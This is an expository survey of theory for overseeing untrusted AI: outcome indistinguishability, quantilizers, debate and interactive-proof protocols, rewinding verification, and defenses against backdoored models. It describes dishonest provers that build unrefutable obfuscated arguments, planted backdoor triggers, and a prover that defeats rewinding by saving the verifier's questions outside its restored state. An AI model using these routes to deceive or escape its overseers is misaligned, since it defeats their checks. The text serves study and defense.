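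The same repair works in general. Write p\* for a patient's true probability and p for the prediction. Let g be the test's probability of outputting 1 if the patient survived, minus its probability of doing so if the patient died. The test's advantage is the size of the average of (p\* − p)g. If this average is above ε, adding εg to every prediction lowers the mean squared distance by at least

2ε × ε − ε² = ε².

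(If the average is below −ε, one subtracts εg instead.) A predictor that starts at 0.5 for everyone has an initial distance of at most 0.25, so it needs at most 1/(4ε²) repairs, or 25 when ε is 0.1. This bound doesn't depend on the number of tests in the class or on how complicated the real world is. The argument needs no hardness assumption, but each repair requires finding a test that fails. The simplest method is to try every test in the class.

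A predictor can pass every test in the class and still be wrong about every individual. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive, half are certain to die, and no test in the class can distinguish the two groups. Predicting a 0.5 chance of survival for everyone would then pass every test, even though each prediction is off by 0.5.

Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access to the predictor and illustrate them with a medical board that audits it. In the table, s is the size of the tests and d is the number of bits that describe a patient. The sizes omit constants, including those in exponents. The last row is for tests of polynomial size.

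| Level | What the test sees besides the patient and outcome | Sufficient predictor size |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing | s/ε² |
| Sample access | The prediction for that patient | s/ε² |
| Oracle access | Predictions for up to q patients of its choice | s · q^(1/ε²) |
| Code access | The predictor's program | d^(2^(1/ε²)) |

The first two levels are closely related to definitions from fairness research. No-access indistinguishability is essentially multi-accuracy, which requires the average prediction to be about right for every group in a chosen collection. Sample access corresponds to multicalibration, which requires that, among the members of each group who receive a prediction of v, about a fraction v have the outcome.

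Suppose a predictor assigns a survival probability of 0.9 to half of a group of patients and 0.1 to the other half, but 50 per cent of each half survive. The average prediction matches the group's survival rate, so the predictor is multi-accurate for that group, but it is not multicalibrated. A test that is given the predictions can detect this by outputting 1 when the prediction is 0.9 and the patient survived, which happens with probability 0.25 on real data and 0.45 on simulated data. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) notes that if the test is given the prediction but not which patient it is for, the requirement becomes ordinary calibration, which ignores groups.

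Oracle access makes the predictor much larger. Each repair adds a test that queries the old predictor, and the new predictor must contain a copy of the old one for each query. With 10 queries per test and 25 repairs, the size grows by a factor of roughly 10²⁵.

Dwork and colleagues use hardness assumptions only to prove that some such growth is unavoidable. They divide the patients into groups whose outcomes follow harder and harder functions. Each function is easy to compute with help from the one before it, so a fast test can check one group's outcomes by querying the predictor about the previous group. To pass all these tests, the predictor has to compute the hardest function. The proof assumes that counting the sets of k mutually linked points in a network of n points takes at least n^(ck) steps for some constant c > 0. One reason to believe this was that it followed from the Exponential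 Time Hypothesis, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models disproved that hypothesis in October 2026. The assumption about counting may still be true. A second lower bound needs only the milder assumption that some problems solvable with polynomial memory have no efficient randomised algorithm.

Dwork and colleagues conclude that people who audit risk scores used in court should at least be able to query the software, because a record of past predictions supports only weaker tests.

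*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) connects the no-access level to leakage simulation, the cryptographic problem of replacing leaked information about a secret with simulated information that a class of tests can't distinguish from it. This connection gave the first lower bound on the complexity of no-access predictors. The Alignment Project, a research fund, suggests a similar standard for AI oversight based on Bayesian inference, because exact inference can take exponential time. It also suggests defining honesty through tests of limited size.

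### Choosing from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers limit the harm from a flawed objective. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how they work. The designer supplies a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take and their probabilities. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by how well they serve its objective and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser.

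If an action has probability P(a) in the base distribution, the quantilizer chooses it with probability at most P(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, multiplying by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

Suppose a disaster costs 1 and anything else costs 0, and the base distribution has an expected cost of 0.0001. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01. It reaches this bound if, among 10,000 equally likely plans, the only disastrous one has the highest score. The quantilizer picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans, so it chooses the disastrous one 1 per cent of the time, while a maximiser always chooses it. At q = 0.0001 the bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing.

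The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful, because the bound holds for every cost function with the same expected cost under the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) explains why no other rule with this bound achieves a higher expected score. If a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, an adversary can put all the cost on that action and break the bound. The quantilizer gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as this limit allows.

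Less selection can even give better results. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs:

| Output | Base probability | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.4 |

A maximiser picks C and gets a quality of 0.4. Sampling from the base distribution gives about 0.74 on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks C with probability 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and A otherwise, for an average of 0.88.

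### Where the bound stops helping

The quantilizer's guarantee requires that the cost never be negative. Suppose half the actions have a hidden benefit of a million and the other half a hidden harm of a million. These effects average to zero under the base distribution, but the quantilizer may pick only harmful actions if those score best. Carey considers hidden effects in both directions realistic for fully autonomous tasks, and shows that only imitation has a guarantee under that assumption. Quantilizers may suit narrower tasks, where people's demonstrations already reveal most of what could go wrong.

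Repeated use also weakens the guarantee, because small risks add up over many decisions. The harm may depend on a combination of decisions, and if three quantilized decisions each make an action 100 times as likely, they can make a particular sequence a million times as likely as under the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) handles sequences by treating the hidden harm as a penalty that adds up from step to step. For problems with finitely many situations, an algorithm can then find the best policy under the guarantee's limit on harm in polynomial time.

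Developers of language models often use a related method called best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. An answer can be picked only if it appears among the N samples, so its probability of being picked is at most N times its base probability. Best-of-100 therefore has the same bound on expected harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that the method can still fail when the reward model poorly approximates what people want.

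Training can also include a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from the base model. In the standard form, the best policy multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no answer becomes more than e^(1/λ) times as likely as under the base model. This limit is about 148 at λ = 0.2 and 22,000 at λ = 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that the effect of a flawed reward grows exponentially as the penalty shrinks.

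Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a more general argument for limiting optimisation. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. For example, a coding agent for an electricity grid that acted at random would rarely get a change accepted. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes.

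### Computation and selection pressure

The guarantees cover different kinds of opponent:

| | Logical inductor | Outcome-indistinguishable predictor | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds against | Every polynomial-time trader | Every test in a chosen class | Every non-negative cost function with a given base cost |
| What is limited | The trader's running time and losses | The test's size and access | How much likelier an action can become |
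| What the opponent can't do | Make unlimited gains | Gain an advantage above ε | Raise the expected cost above 1/q times the base cost |

A quantilizer limits how strongly it selects among plans. Suppose a harmful plan has probability 10⁻¹² under the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it with probability at most 10⁻¹⁰, even if it has unlimited computing power and ranks every plan perfectly. A limit on computation gives no such protection if the plan is easy to find, because a maximiser running on a laptop might find it.

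None of these guarantees needs a hardness assumption. Encryption needs one because the honest parties do far less computation than the attacker, so they must rely on a problem that is hard for the attacker to solve. A logical inductor has enough time to simulate its opponents, and the constructed predictor contains the tests that earlier versions failed. A person overseeing a more capable model has neither advantage, so neither construction solves that person's problem.

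The quantilizer's bound follows from simple arithmetic, but someone still has to show that the base distribution is safe. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that disasters have a base probability below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 disaster-free samples. With q = 0.01, keeping the risk per decision to 10⁻¹¹ requires a base probability of at most 10⁻¹³, and showing that by sampling would take about 30 trillion disaster-free samples.

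## Debate and interactive proofs with untrusted AI systems

Unlike a logical inductor, a person overseeing a more capable AI system can't simulate the opponent. Interactive proofs don't require simulation. A weak verifier questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust, then decides whether to accept the prover's claim.

### Soundness against every prover

Suppose a prover claims that 2 is not a perfect square modulo 15. The verifier secretly picks a random number r that shares no factor with 15, tosses a coin to choose between r² and 2r², and sends the prover the remainder when the chosen number is divided by 15. The prover has to say which was chosen. The remainder of r² is always 1 or 4, and that of 2r² is always 2 or 8, so a prover that recognises squares is right every time.

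Suppose the prover falsely claims that 4 is not a square. The verifier sends r² or 4r², and in either case the value is equally likely to be 1 or 4. The message therefore carries no information about the coin, so any prover guesses the coin correctly half the time, however much it computes. The chance that a false claim survives 20 rounds is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. The same test works modulo numbers so large that the verifier could not recognise squares without help.

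An interactive proof must be complete, which means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim. It must also be sound. For every false claim x and every prover P,

Pr[the verifier accepts x after questioning P] ≤ δ,

where δ is a small error probability.

Soundness has the same form as a cryptographic security claim. The prover is the attacker, and soundness bounds the probability that it gets the verifier to accept a false claim. The verifier's program is fixed before the prover is chosen, so the bound covers provers built or trained to deceive that verifier, whatever their goals. Statistical soundness means the bound holds even for provers with unlimited computing power, and it needs no hardness assumption. Computational soundness covers only probabilistic polynomial-time (PPT) provers.

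Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum apply this idea to AI with self-proving models, as Chen, Kalai and Xi explain in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026). Such a model learns to give an answer and an interactive proof that the answer is correct. For example, a model asked for the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 could answer 6 and add that 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers, and the equation shows that every common divisor also divides 6, so none is larger than 6. Good training makes the model's proofs succeed more often, but soundness depends only on the verifier.

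### Human judgement as an oracle

Self-proving models work for tasks with an exact mathematical definition. Other tasks, such as checking whether every passage of a contract is acceptable, depend on human judgement, which nobody can write down as a program. Theorists therefore model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers one question at a time. A person has to read something each time the verifier queries the oracle, while an AI system makes its queries by predicting what the person would answer.

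A theorem relativizes if it remains true when all parties can query the same oracle, whatever that oracle computes. Chen and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, which holds that a result about interactive proofs "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. The best-known result, by Adi Shamir, does not relativize. He proved that a polynomial-time verifier can question a single prover to check any computation that uses polynomial memory, even one that takes exponential time. His proof rewrites the computation as a polynomial, which requires the computation's program. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that the theorem is false for computations that can query a black box.

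For example, suppose the contract has a million passages, exactly one of which is unacceptable, and the prover claims that all are fine. The prover can send the same messages it would send if the claim were true. The verifier can detect the false claim only by asking a person about the bad passage, and 1,000 random checks have a 0.1 per cent chance of including it. But if a second AI system were rewarded for refuting the prover, it could name the bad passage, and the person would have to read only that one.

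### Debate with unlimited debaters

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to debate each other before a human judge, who decides which one wins. One system, here called the proponent, defends an answer, and the other, the critic, disputes it.

"AI Safety via Debate" models the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm. A judge working alone can answer only questions solvable in polynomial time. If one system supplies an argument for the judge to check, the judge can also answer questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. With polynomially many rounds between two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. This theorem relativizes, meaning that it still holds when all the algorithms involved can query the same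 oracle.

One example is counting primes. Suppose the proponent claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The critic asks for separate counts for 1 to 50 and 51 to 100. The true counts are 15 and 10, so if the proponent's numbers add up to 26, at least one is wrong. The critic picks a wrong one and asks the proponent to split that range again. After at most seven splits, the dispute is about a single number. For example, the proponent may have to claim that 51 is prime, which the judge can refute by checking that 51 = 3 × 17. Counting the primes up to a 100-digit number would take only about 333 splits, but the critic has to know the correct count for every range it considers.

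The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the critic can always find the error. It also assumes that one of them argues for the correct answer. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that this assumption depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

### Arguments that nobody can refute

Real debaters have limited computing power, so refuting a lie can be much harder than telling it. Suppose x is the product of two large random primes and the proponent claims that x is prime. The proponent divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly show that x is not prime with the Miller–Rabin test, so they know that at least one of the ten claims is false. The critic would have to factor x to find out which. Without the factors, it can only guess an interval, and the proponent then splits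 that interval into ten smaller ones.

Beth Barnes described this obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020, after it had arisen unplanned in experiments on debate. As *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) summarises it, the dishonest debater could build long, complicated arguments to which the honest one had no short reply. In the example, the assumption that factoring is hard protects the dishonest debater as well as users of RSA.

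The judge can't solve the problem by believing a critic that says "there is a mistake somewhere, but I can't find it", because a dishonest critic could say the same about a correct argument.

### Checking one step of a written argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid obfuscated arguments by requiring the proponent to write out the whole argument in T steps that a person could check, some of which require human judgement. The critic reads all the steps and names one it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Naming one step in a million takes 20 bits. An honest proponent's argument has no wrong steps, and any argument for a false conclusion has at least one. An honest debater on either side therefore wins with work roughly proportional to T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The researchers call this doubly-efficient debate because both the honest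 debaters and the judge are efficient.

The protocol also uses cross-examination, in which the judge and the debaters can question separate copies of each debater, and the copies can't communicate with each other. A similar theorem holds without cross-examination, but the judge's work then grows with the amount of memory the computation uses.

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so the researchers extended the protocol to an oracle with random answers:

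1. At each step, the proponent states a probability p that the next bit of the computation is 1, given what is already written.
2. Each debater asks a fresh copy of its opponent for a random number between 0 and 1. The debaters add the two numbers and keep the fractional part. The next bit is 1 if the result is at most p, and 0 otherwise. One honest copy is enough to make the result random.
3. The critic may stop the debate at any step and dispute p.
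4. The judge then samples human answers for that step. If their average differs too much from p, the critic wins, and otherwise the proponent wins.

If the critic never objects, the last bit of the computation is the verdict.

Suppose the task is to review studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and the proponent excludes one study as flawed. The proponent states a probability of ¾ that a human rater would find a clear flaw in it. If the critic disputes this probability, the organisers show the study to human raters, and the proponent wins if close to ¾ of them find a clear flaw.

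Because the judge tolerates small errors in p, a dishonest proponent could make one at every step. The theorem therefore needs a condition to stop small errors from adding up to a wrong verdict. A computation M is K-Lipschitz at the oracle O if, for every other oracle O′ and every input x,

|Pr[M with O outputs 1] − Pr[M with O′ outputs 1]| < K × (the largest difference between the two oracles' probabilities of answering 1 to any question).

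Suppose a plan is acceptable only if 100 independent judgements are all favourable. If each is favourable with probability 0.99, the plan passes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. If each is favourable with probability 0.98, it passes with probability 0.13. Lowering the probability for each judgement by 0.01 lowers the plan's probability of passing by 0.23, so K must be above 23.

Under this condition, the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate can raise that probability. The number of human answers the judge needs is proportional to K². If K is constant, this number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it is still large. With K = 1, the published protocol uses about 20 million samples so that the judge can detect an error of 1/600 in p. If K grows as fast as √T, the number of answers grows as fast as T, so debate doesn't reduce the human work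 needed.

The theorem also assumes that the honest debater can predict human answers accurately, and that those answers are right. Having to write everything out is another serious restriction. For a large piece of software, the proponent would have to explain how every part works in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) finds that a correct verdict does not determine what else the transcript conveys to the judge.

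### Rewarding a critic for knowing what it doesn't know

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues return to arguments that the debaters write out only where they disagree. The proponent, here called the prover, splits its claim into q subclaims. The critic, called the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true, but does not have to find a false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this for the chosen subclaim, over d levels, until a person can judge what is left.

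Suppose there are ten subclaims, one is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each a probability of 0.9. If the next judgement is the final one, a prover that says "too low" about a random subclaim gains 0.1 when it is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover can profit from a false subclaim only if it knows something about where the false subclaim is.

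The protocol also rewards the prover for catching inconsistent estimates. If the estimator gives a claim a probability of 0.9, and its estimates for the subclaims then imply 0.6, a prover that says "too high" gains 0.3 on average. The stakes rise with each level, so an honest prover that eventually exposes a bad estimate gains more than it lost earlier.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove soundness using outcome indistinguishability. The same process of repeated repairs that produces a predictor that passes every test in a class also produces an estimator whose probabilities the prover can't distinguish from the truth. The estimator needs only a limited number of calls to the prover's program, so it doesn't have to factor large numbers if the prover can't. This proves only that such an estimator exists. Nobody can carry out the construction, because each repair requires the true answers, so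 developers have to hope that training finds an equally good estimator.

An honest prover needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose a conclusion requires all of 99 subclaims to be true. If the answer to one randomly chosen subclaim is wrong, each answer is wrong with probability only 1/99, but the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 99. If a majority is enough and two-thirds of the subclaims are true, ρ is about 4. An honest prover with only an unstable argument may fail to defend a true claim, but instability doesn't help a dishonest prover win. Mathematical proofs are typically unstable because every step matters, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking them with a proof assistant such as Lean instead.

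If the argument is stable and the prover knows the correct answers to its subclaims, its average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. On the other side, for every prover there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to

Pr[the prover's answer is right] / ρ^(d+1) + η.

The estimator can make η smaller by computing more, so a prover that often lies earns less than an honest one. The estimator's size grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q) / η², among other factors, where q is the number of subclaims. For nine subclaims, 2^(3q) alone is about 134 million, so the theorem is useful only for arguments that split into a few subclaims at a time.

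The guarantee is also weaker than that of doubly-efficient debate, where one honest critic beats every dishonest proponent, because here the estimator is chosen after the prover and may have to be different for each one. The payoff is an average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. If training reaches the right kind of equilibrium, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, provided that the conditions on its arguments fail with probability at most ε/ρ^(d+1). For 95 per cent accuracy with ρ = 4 and five levels, the conditions may fail on only about 2.4 questions in a million.

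The first version of the paper, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error and became co-authors.

### Choosing what to check by sensitivity

Those three and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Li, Xun and colleagues published it in October 2026 as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The proponent splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The debaters agree in advance how these answers determine the conclusion, for instance by majority. The critic first checks how sensitive the conclusion is to wrong answers. If it is too sensitive, the proponent loses immediately. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

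Suppose a statistical method is justified if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and the proponent says that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so the proponent is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic that knows nothing about the papers can pick one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26 per cent, of finding a false claim. If the proponent says that only 50 papers support the method, one wrong claim could reverse the conclusion, and the critic's chance of finding it would be 1 in 50. The critic should then object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

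For other ways of combining answers, the critic gives each subclaim a nonnegative weight so that every set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Among the weightings that satisfy this condition, the critic uses one with the smallest sum. This smallest sum, called the fractional block sensitivity, equals the stability parameter ρ. The critic then picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, correcting the proponent's false answers would change it, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1, and the critic picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

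The critic therefore exposes a false claim over d levels with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this bound is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates, each ending in one human judgement, are enough to expose a false claim with probability 99 per cent. If every claim splits into 99 subclaims, checking all the questions at the bottom level would take about 9.5 billion judgements. An honest proponent that knows the answers and has a stable enough argument wins every debate, so repetition does not hurt it.

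The argument that no interval contains a factor of x fails this protocol's sensitivity check, because one wrong answer changes the conclusion. If x is prime, the proponent can instead argue that most of 99 randomly chosen Miller–Rabin tests return "prime". Every test returns "prime" when x is prime, and each does so with probability at most ¼ when x is composite. Reversing a unanimous result takes 50 wrong answers, so ρ is only about 2.

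This guarantee holds for every individual question, and each debater's best strategy is to follow the protocol honestly whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box. Suppose an argument has sensitivity at least ρ at every step, and all the questions at the bottom are different. If the critic and the judge together ask too few of these questions, they will rarely check some set of answers that would change the conclusion if the answers were different. To be right with probability 90 per cent, they need to ask at least 0.8 × ρᵈ questions, where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 820 questions. Getting past this limit would require an assumption about how human judgement works, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read human judgement like a program.

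The protocols assume different things about the two sides:

| Protocol | What an honest debater needs | Opponents covered | Arguments covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Unlimited computing power | Unlimited | Any computation with polynomial memory |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Time to write or read the whole argument | Unlimited | Those written out in steps a person can check |
| Prover–estimator debate | Prover: correct answers to its subclaims. Estimator: more computation than the prover | Unlimited estimators; provers from a chosen class | Stable ones |
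| Li and colleagues' protocol | Proponent: correct answers to its subclaims. Critic: the ability to calculate weights | Unlimited | Stable ones |

In the last protocol, the critic only calculates weights and picks at random. A trusted program could do that, so the judge might not need a second AI system.

### Proofs without a truthful debater

Debate fails if neither system argues for the truth. Two copies of one model might share the same harmful goal, and oversight matters most when developers don't know whether they can trust any of their models. Chen and colleagues therefore return to a single prover. Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that no efficient proof system can cover every computation that queries an oracle, so Chen and colleagues restrict the computations they consider.

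They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose ε is 0.1. A prover that claims a false output must then misreport more than 10 per cent of the answers. A verifier that checks 22 random answers misses all the wrong ones with probability below

0.9²² ≈ 0.098.

The verifier needs 264 checks to reduce the error to 2⁻⁴⁰, whether the computation involves a thousand questions or a billion.

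Sampling works only if the prover can't change its answers after learning which ones the verifier will check. The verifier also has to know that the recorded answers really lead to the claimed output, without repeating the computation. One of Chen and colleagues' protocols solves both problems with cryptography:

1. The prover records every question and answer. It hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the resulting hashes in pairs, until one short hash is left, and sends that to the verifier.
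2. The prover gives a succinct argument, a proof much shorter than the computation, that it knows records which match the hash and lead to the claimed output.
3. The verifier picks random positions. The prover reveals those records and the hashes that connect them to the short one, about 20 hashes for each of a million records. The verifier then puts the same questions to a person and compares the answers.

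This protocol is sound only against probabilistic polynomial-time (PPT) provers, because a prover that could find collisions in the hash function could change its answers. Another of their protocols is sound against provers with unlimited computing power, but the verifier's work grows with the size of the computation.

They also have a protocol for computations that aren't robust, if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions and another that encodes all the answers. The verifier compares them with the oracle at a single random point. Two different polynomials of degree at most a million agree on at most a million points, so if there are 2¹²⁸ points to choose from, a wrong polynomial passes with probability at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁸. A database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial, but the verifier then needs a trustworthy way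 to evaluate it at points outside the database. Nobody has shown that human judgement has the form of a low-degree polynomial.

Robustness seems reasonable when the answers come from people, because a conclusion that depends on one fallible answer is unreliable. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. But this does not help with the contract, one of their motivating examples. If all 1,000 passages of a contract have to be acceptable, a prover can hide one bad passage by misreporting one answer in 1,000. If nine people judge every passage, the prover has to misreport five answers in 9,000, an even smaller fraction. The verifier's 22 checks would then find a wrong answer only about 1.2 per cent of the time. A truthful critic could name the bad passage. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn redundancy into robustness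 in general, and which real oversight tasks are robust.

### Rewinding the prover

The hashes are meant to stop the prover from adapting its answers to the verifier's questions. A developer who runs the prover can also do this by saving the model's state and restoring it before each question. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) lets the verifier rewind the actual prover in this way, as cryptographers do with hypothetical attackers in security proofs.

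Suppose the prover is meant to have a list of a million answers, and the verifier wants to see answers 5 and 900. If the verifier asks for both in one conversation, the prover can choose answer 900 knowing that it was also asked for answer 5. The verifier instead saves the prover's state, asks for answer 5, restores the state, and asks for answer 900. Each reply then depends only on the saved state and the current question, as if the prover had written down the whole list in advance.

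The soundness definition covers every function from sequences of messages to replies, including provers with unlimited computing power, and needs no hardness assumption. Guan and colleagues count this as an advantage because AI is putting cryptographic assumptions under increasing scrutiny. For ε-robust computations, the number of oracle queries the verifier needs is proportional to 1/ε. After reading the computation's description once, the verifier can check each new run in time nearly proportional to the length of the input and output, plus 1/ε. The honest prover's work is proportional to the size of the computation.

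The guarantee holds only if the prover keeps no memory outside the state that the verifier restores. If a model could save the verifier's questions to a file or send them to another running process, it could recover them after the rewind, and the guarantee would fail. The saved state must also include the source of the prover's random choices. Developers therefore need to isolate the model completely while they question it.

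Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that identifies the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time from only six bright pixels. The computation runs the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and checks whether a majority of its answers agree with a proposed digit. The computation made between 2⁸ (256) and 2²⁶ (about 67 million) oracle queries. At every size, the verifier needed a median of about 76 queries for an error of 2⁻⁴⁰. This agrees with the sampling formula, since the typical robustness was about 0.31 and (1 − 0.31)⁷⁶ is about 2⁻⁴¹. The verifier became faster than running the computation directly when the computation made about seven million queries, and took an eighth of the time at the largest size. The prover took about 60 times as long as the computation.

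In a second experiment, Guan and colleagues modified Flock, a modern system for proving that someone has computed a hash function correctly. Replacing its cryptographic commitments with rewinding made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster, though part of the gain came from a lower security setting. A cheating prover in Flock can retry in private until it finds a proof that passes, so Flock is designed for 128 bits of security. A prover that the verifier rewinds gets one attempt per run, so Guan and colleagues consider 40 bits enough.

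The digit experiment shows that the protocol runs, but not that such a task needs it. Guan and colleagues selected 50 images for which the computation was robust, and they point out that the verifier could have estimated the majority alone with about as many queries. A prover becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or uses earlier answers to choose later questions. Their theorem covers such computations if they are robust, but the experiments included none. Guan and colleagues also did not count the work of saving and restoring the prover, although a large AI model's state would have to be copied before every question.

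## Defending a model against hidden triggers

An interactive proof lets a verifier check one answer with the prover's help, but most models supply no proofs. A model that behaves well on almost every input may still misbehave on a rare one. If someone planted this behavior, the model has a backdoor, and the rare input is its trigger.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax office that buys a model for spotting fraudulent returns. The model is right 90 per cent of the time, but a small secret change to a return, such as a different way of writing the address, always gets the return approved. The supplier can sell these changes to tax evaders. Random tests are unlikely to expose the backdoor, because they would rarely include a trigger.

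Inspecting the model may not help either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant triggers that no efficient algorithm can find. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore study an easier task in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), where the defender sees each input as it arrives and has to say whether it is a trigger.

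### The backdoor game

Both sides know a class F of functions, each of which outputs 0 or 1 on every n-bit input. The game then runs as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must differ from f on x\*, but on a random input from D it may differ with probability at most ε.
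4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f\* with the trigger.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. It wins if it accepts f or rejects f\*.

The defender gets a full description of the function and can draw more inputs from D along with the function's outputs on them. If the attacker breaks the rule in step 3, the defender wins whenever it receives f\*. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including attackers that know the strategy and have unlimited computing power.

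The winner of this game depends only on whether two functions differ, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful, as someone must in the game of Villa and colleagues. The attacker's main handicap is that it can't choose the trigger, so its method has to work for a random one.

### A class small enough to check by hand

Suppose inputs are four bits long and all equally likely, and F contains sixteen functions, each of which outputs 1 on a different input and 0 on the other fifteen. The attacker picks the function that outputs 1 on 0000, and the trigger turns out to be 0110. The only function in F that gives a different answer on 0110 is the one that outputs 1 there. It differs from the attacker's function on two inputs, 0000 and 0110, so the attacker needs ε to be at least 2/16.

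The defender can reject whenever the function outputs 1 on the given input. This fails only if that input is 0000, so the defender wins with probability 15/16.

The attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger. If it saw the trigger 0110 first, it could choose the function that outputs 1 on 0110 as the original and a function that outputs 1 on a different, randomly chosen input as the backdoored one. This would remove a backdoor instead of inserting one. With a small adjustment for coincidences, the defender would see a random function from F and an unrelated random input whether it received the original or the backdoored function, so it could only guess which it had.

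Now let F contain all 65,536 functions on four-bit inputs. The attacker picks f at random and flips its output on the trigger, which requires an ε of only 1/16. The altered function is also uniformly random, so the defender wins at most half the time.

The two classes differ in their Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in the class produce every possible pattern of outputs. The first class has VC dimension 1, because none of its functions outputs 1 on more than one input. The second has VC dimension 16.

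Christiano and colleagues prove that the VC dimension d largely determines how well a defender with unlimited computing power can do. Some strategy always wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and no strategy can guarantee more than

max(½, 1 − (d − 1)ε/2).

With d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, the best guarantee lies between 98.5 and 99.95 per cent.

In the proof, the defender learns the function again from scratch. In this example, it draws a sample of 200,000 random inputs with the outputs of the function it received, uses them to predict the output on the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the actual output. Most samples of this size contain no input on which f and f\* differ, so the prediction usually matches f even if the defender was given f\*. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote to reduce the effect of samples that do contain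 such an input.

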